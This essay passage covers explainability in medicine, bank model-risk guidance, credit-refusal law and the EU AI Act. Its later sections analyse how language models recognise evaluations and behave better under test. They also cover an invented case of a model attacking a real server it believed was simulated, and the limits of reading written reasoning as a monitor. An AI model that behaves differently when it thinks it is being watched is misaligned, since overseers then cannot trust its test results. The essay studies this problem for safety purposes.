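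Doctors' own judgment is often opaque too. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses may be unable to say which facts were decisive, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. A computer model's accuracy is at least easy to measure. London concludes that choosing a less accurate model because it is simpler puts patients at risk, unless there is good evidence of an offsetting benefit.

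He does not think a good test score is enough. He argues that regulators should approve a system for a specific task, as they approve a drug for particular illnesses. In his view, developers should also compare it with standard care in trials that measure what happens to patients, and hospitals should keep checking its accuracy as practice changes. His argument therefore assumes that a controlled trial has shown a benefit, that conditions stay close to those of the trial, and that monitoring will catch a failure in time.

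### How far an AI system resembles a drug

Most accuracy figures in machine learning come from test sets, which compare predictions with outcomes already on record, without changing anyone's treatment. A trial of aspirin, by contrast, compares people who took it with people who did not. An accurate prediction does no good if doctors ignore it, and it can do harm if they trust it too much, so a less accurate model that doctors understand might help patients more. But only a trial could show that it does, so this objection supports London's demand for trials while weakening the case for choosing models by accuracy alone.

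London argues that the pneumonia model correctly predicted how many asthmatics die under the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a decision nobody had validated it for. That is correct, but someone has to notice that the model is being used for a different decision. The team noticed because it could read the rule about asthma. A trial would also have exposed the problem, but with the invented death rates of 5% in intensive care and 20% at home, sending 100 asthmatics home would cause about 15 extra deaths.

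The assumption of stable conditions is safer for drugs than for models. The body's response to aspirin hardly changes from one decade to the next, but a model may rely on a camera, a hospital's habits or the order in which doctors request tests, which can all change. Cox's objection about changed conditions therefore fully applies to models. A drug also stays the same molecule, while a retrained model can match the old version on every test and still behave differently elsewhere, so a trial of a model is evidence about one version only.

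Monitoring works if people can see the outcomes soon enough and can tolerate the first few failures. A bank that turns away a good borrower never learns of its mistake, because it sees repayments only from the people it accepted. Borrowers can take years to default on a mortgage. If a single failure does irreversible harm, monitoring detects it only after the harm is done.

Another objection concerns the patient's part in the decision. Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that if AI systems come to surpass doctors, doctors will have a professional duty to follow verdicts without understanding the basis for them. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that doctor and patient decide together. London could reply that patients already accept lithium without knowing how it works. But those patients can ask why the doctor thinks lithium suits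 them in particular, and a doctor relying on a black box may be able to say only that the model is usually right.

London's argument is strongest for narrow tasks like reading medical images, where there are many cases and a later test can confirm the answer. It weakens as tasks get broader and outcomes get harder to see.

### What bank examiners look for

In 2011, US bank supervisors issued guidance on model risk, meaning the losses a bank can suffer from relying on a wrong or misused model. The guidance, known as SR 11-7, called for a review of each model's conceptual soundness and for outcomes analysis. Cox would have cared most about the review, which examines the model's design, including the assumptions, the choice of data and the judgments behind them. Outcomes analysis, which would have mattered most to Breiman, compares the model's outputs with what actually happened.

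On April 17, 2026, the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps both parts but relaxes the first. The agencies now write that reviewing a model's theory may be important in some cases, while interpretability measures or comparisons with other models "may be more practical" in others. So a bank could validate a boosted-tree model of loan defaults without a theory of why its inputs predict default. But comparisons with other models can miss a fault, because models trained on the same records can share it, as the pneumonia models did.

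Efron would have approved of much of the rest of the agencies' guidance. It mentions testing on later periods as well as on held-out cases. His random forest had an error rate of 2% on held-out cases and 24% on later ones. The agencies also want "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough standing to get the model changed. They warn that an accurate model carries high risk if people use it for the wrong purpose.

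The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank will not face criticism merely for departing from it, although supervisors can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the agencies also rescinded a 1997 document on examining credit-scoring models, which was current when Hoadley complained about regulators who wanted "super interpretability".

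The guidance on explaining and testing models also currently leaves out generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. These models are the hardest to explain. The agencies call them novel and rapidly evolving, and leave banks to choose suitable controls. KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about them.

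### Reasons for refusing credit

A low average error is little comfort to someone denied a loan, and US law gives that person a right to reasons. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its rules, known as Regulation B, require a lender that turns down an application to give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires anyone who acts against a person because of a consumer report, including employers, landlords and insurers, to notify that person, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024).

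The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that the duty to give reasons applies to complicated models, so a lender may not use an algorithm too complex for the lender to give specific and accurate reasons. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023), a second circular said that lenders could not rely on the checklist of common reasons in the bureau's sample form if it failed to identify the real reasons. The bureau withdrew the 2022 circular on May 12, 2025. The duty in the act and Regulation B remains, because a circular only interprets the law, but lenders no longer have the bureau's explicit statement that a model's complexity does not excuse them from it.

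Finding the reasons for a rejection is easy with a scorecard. If late payments lower an applicant's score by 40 points and a short credit history lowers it by five, late payments are the main reason. With other models, there may be no single main reason. Suppose a model rejects only people who have both a large debt and a short credit history. Removing either problem would get a rejected applicant approved, so each looks decisive. But adding just one to an applicant with neither wouldn't change the decision, so neither looks decisive by itself. Both descriptions are accurate, and the lender has to choose which to give.

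### A phone contract for €10 a month

In a judgment published by BAILII, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what counts as an explanation of an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit insufficient.

When CK asked how the company had reached its assessment, it said it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit, which could hardly explain the refusal. The Vienna court that heard the case saw clear signs that the company's information was wrong. An expert advised the court that CK should receive her data, the formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have earned the same value. The expert also wanted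 the company to list scores that the same rule had produced over the surrounding year, so that CK could check all this.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 on February 27, 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that automates credit assessments must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person assessed can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result may help. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

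The duty also applies to companies that only supply scores. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* cites the Court's 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, under which a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation like the stock picker's trees unless someone has checked it against the model, but they do not rule out black boxes. A company can find out how different data would have changed a decision by changing the data and running the model again, without understanding the computation in between. CK could have used the result to find a wrong address or date of birth in her file, which is a real protection, but she could not have used it to judge whether the model was any good.

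An answer of this kind can also go out of date. Ganesh and colleagues cite several studies in which a change that would reverse one model's decision often fails to reverse the decision of another, equally accurate model. Suppose a lender says that paying off €2,000 of debt would have led to approval. The applicant spends six months paying it off, but meanwhile the lender retrains its model, and the new version puts more weight on how long someone has held a job. The lender rejects the applicant again, even though its explanation was true of the old model.

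### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The European Union's AI Act also gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to ask the organization that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). This right covers most of the uses listed as high-risk in the act's Annex III. These uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*).

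Article 86 is formally in force, but it probably has little practical effect until December 2027. The act as a whole has applied since August 2, 2026, and Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions. However, Article 86 depends on the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, which now apply only from December 2, 2027. Lawmakers moved that date in a July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards were late.

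Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. CK's case concerned a fully automated decision, which data protection law covers. Article 86 will matter more when a loan officer bases the decision on a model's output. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge the decision effectively, as the Court required for CK.

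### Testing a model that can recognize a test

The legal duties to explain apply to decisions about individual people. For the most capable language models, the main question before release is how the model will behave across millions of conversations and tasks. Developers give the model many prepared prompts and tasks and count how often it does something harmful, using this sample of its behavior as a test set.

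To draw conclusions about real use, evaluators must assume, as Breiman did, that real use resembles the test. They must also assume that the model does not behave differently because it is being tested. Breiman did not have to worry about this because his decision tree for detecting chlorine could not distinguish test compounds from any others. A language model's training data includes text about AI testing, and the model can detect signs that a scenario is staged.

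A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let $p$ be the share of tests that the model recognizes, $r_1$ its rate of harmful behavior in those tests, and $r_0$ its rate in the rest. Then

$$\text{measured rate} = p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_0.$$

Suppose a model recognizes 80% of its tests as tests and always behaves well in them, but does something harmful in 1% of the others. The measured rate of harmful behavior is then 0.2%. If the model never mistakes real use for a test, the rate in real use is 1%, five times the measured rate. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 0.2% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 1%.

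If the developer knew which tests the model recognized, it could discard them. Suppose the model's output shows suspicion in only half of the tests it recognizes. Discarding that half leaves 60% of all the tests, and the measured rate among them is 0.33%, still only a third of the rate in use.

Developers have found that models respond to being tested, and they report this in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reported that the model recognized many of the company's alignment tests as tests and generally behaved unusually well afterward. In one automated set of tests, about 13% of the transcripts contained remarks by the model about being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) described tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, in which the model deceived less often when its reasoning mentioned being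 evaluated.

A correlation like this does not prove that recognizing the test caused the better behavior, because the right action may also be most obvious in the most obviously staged scenarios. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns inside Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with recognizing a test, some kinds of misaligned behavior became more common. This supports the view that recognizing a test affects behavior, but suppressing a pattern can have side effects, so the experiment doesn't measure the size of the effect in ordinary use.

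The problem remained in 2026. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Apollo saw so many references to testing in the model's reasoning that it did not make a formal assessment. Apollo thought its tests could provide little evidence for or against the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Withholding an assessment is reasonable when nobody knows $p$ or $r_0$ in the calculation above.

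### When the real world looks like a test

A model can also mistake reality for a test. Suppose testers ask a model to break into a simulated company network and tell it that everything it can reach is part of the simulation. But someone has misconfigured the network, leaving the model connected to the internet, and it attacks a real company's server.

The testers' false statement would make the mistake easier to understand, but a careful engineer who saw signs of a live system would stop to check. A model that had the same evidence and carried on would be acting recklessly, even if it concealed nothing.

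In this invented case, the model behaves worse when it believes it is being tested, because its assigned task is to attack systems and an attack inside a simulation hurts nobody. In the alignment tests, the same belief seems to have improved behavior. So $r_1$ can be higher or lower than $r_0$, and an overseer can't assume that tests make every model look safer than it is. One remedy, making tests more realistic, would give a model less reason to behave differently in them, but would also make it more important that the model treats a doubtful situation as real.

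### Good averages and bad moments

Tests can mislead even when a model behaves the same as it would outside them. A hard benchmark shows the most difficult things a model can do but not how often it fails at easy ones, which may matter more to a person relying on it.

An average score also hides how failures are distributed. Suppose two models each answer 96% of 500 easy questions correctly. One gets the same 20 questions wrong on every try, while the other has a 4% chance of failing any question on any try. Their scores on a single run would be about the same. Over five runs, however, the first model would answer 96% of the questions correctly every time, and the second about 82%. Users can learn which questions to avoid with the first model, but they cannot predict when the second will fail.

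Consistency matters most for agents, which have to get many steps right. If each step succeeds 97% of the time and errors are independent, an agent completes a 20-step task 54% of the time. An agent can raise that figure by checking and correcting its own work, but a single-answer benchmark does not measure how well it does this.

### Reading what a model writes before it answers

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and people or other models can read it. The written steps can show whether a correct answer came from sound reasoning, a lucky guess or a leaked answer key, which a test score cannot. They can also reveal a plan before the model carries it out. Much of the evidence that models recognize tests exists only because their written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test.

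A model's written reasoning is better evidence that something is wrong than that nothing is. An overseer has good reason to step in if a model writes that it will hide an error from the user, but learns less if the model writes nothing suspicious, because the written steps may not match the computation behind the answer. Written reasoning is most informative on problems the model can't solve without it, since part of the computation must then go through the written steps. If later models can solve harder problems without writing out the steps, overseers will learn less from reading their reasoning.

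### Can testing and monitoring be enough?

People who answer yes can apply London's argument to AI in general. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, draw them from records of real use and repeat each one many times. A developer can start by releasing a system for small tasks, with a person approving each important action, and extend its use as its track record grows. Monitors can check what the system does, which matters more than its internal reasoning. We also let doctors and pilots make risky decisions even though we don't know how their brains work.

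Supporters of this view can add that a duty to understand the mechanism would be hard to meet honestly, because even a tiny network can have many conflicting explanations that pass the usual tests. If regulators demanded an explanation anyway, companies might supply one that satisfied the regulators but was wrong about the model. London describes a related problem in medicine, where a readable model can lead people to treat its associations as causes.

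The opposing view starts from failures that are too rare to test for. Suppose a system does something disastrous once in a million tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of missing it, yet ten million uses would produce about ten disasters. Monitoring and correction are enough if the disaster is a badly wrong translation, but not if it is an attack on a hospital's network. Engineers can certify a bridge for a storm it has never been through because they know how it carries a load, and they could not do so from a record of calm days alone.

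This argument is stronger when a model recognizes that it is being tested. More behavioral testing cannot by itself show that behavior in tests is representative. Anthropic's experiment on Sonnet 4.5 went further by changing the model's internals. The comparison with doctors and pilots also has limits. People have long experience of how other people behave when nobody is watching, and every copy of a model may share the same fault, whereas one doctor's lapse affects that doctor's patients.

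Simon and colleagues hope that theory will eventually identify the variables that matter in large models and so give safety work rigorous foundations. For now, partial methods have a more modest use as additional tests that are harder for a model to pass just by behaving well. An overseer can learn something by checking a network for signs that it has recognized a test, even without a complete account of the network. Where a smaller model is enough, an overseer could also insist on one built to be explained, such as Steerling-8B in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

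Much of the disagreement arises because people expect different kinds of failure. Testing and monitoring can be enough where early failures are small, visible and similar to later ones, as in most of Hoadley's credit scoring. Where the first failure would be intolerable, a clean test record is not enough evidence, and current methods of explanation cannot provide the rest. The overseer can still limit what the system can do by withholding passwords, network access or the power to act without approval. Those limits also need checking, but people can find a misconfigured internet connection without knowing how the model works.
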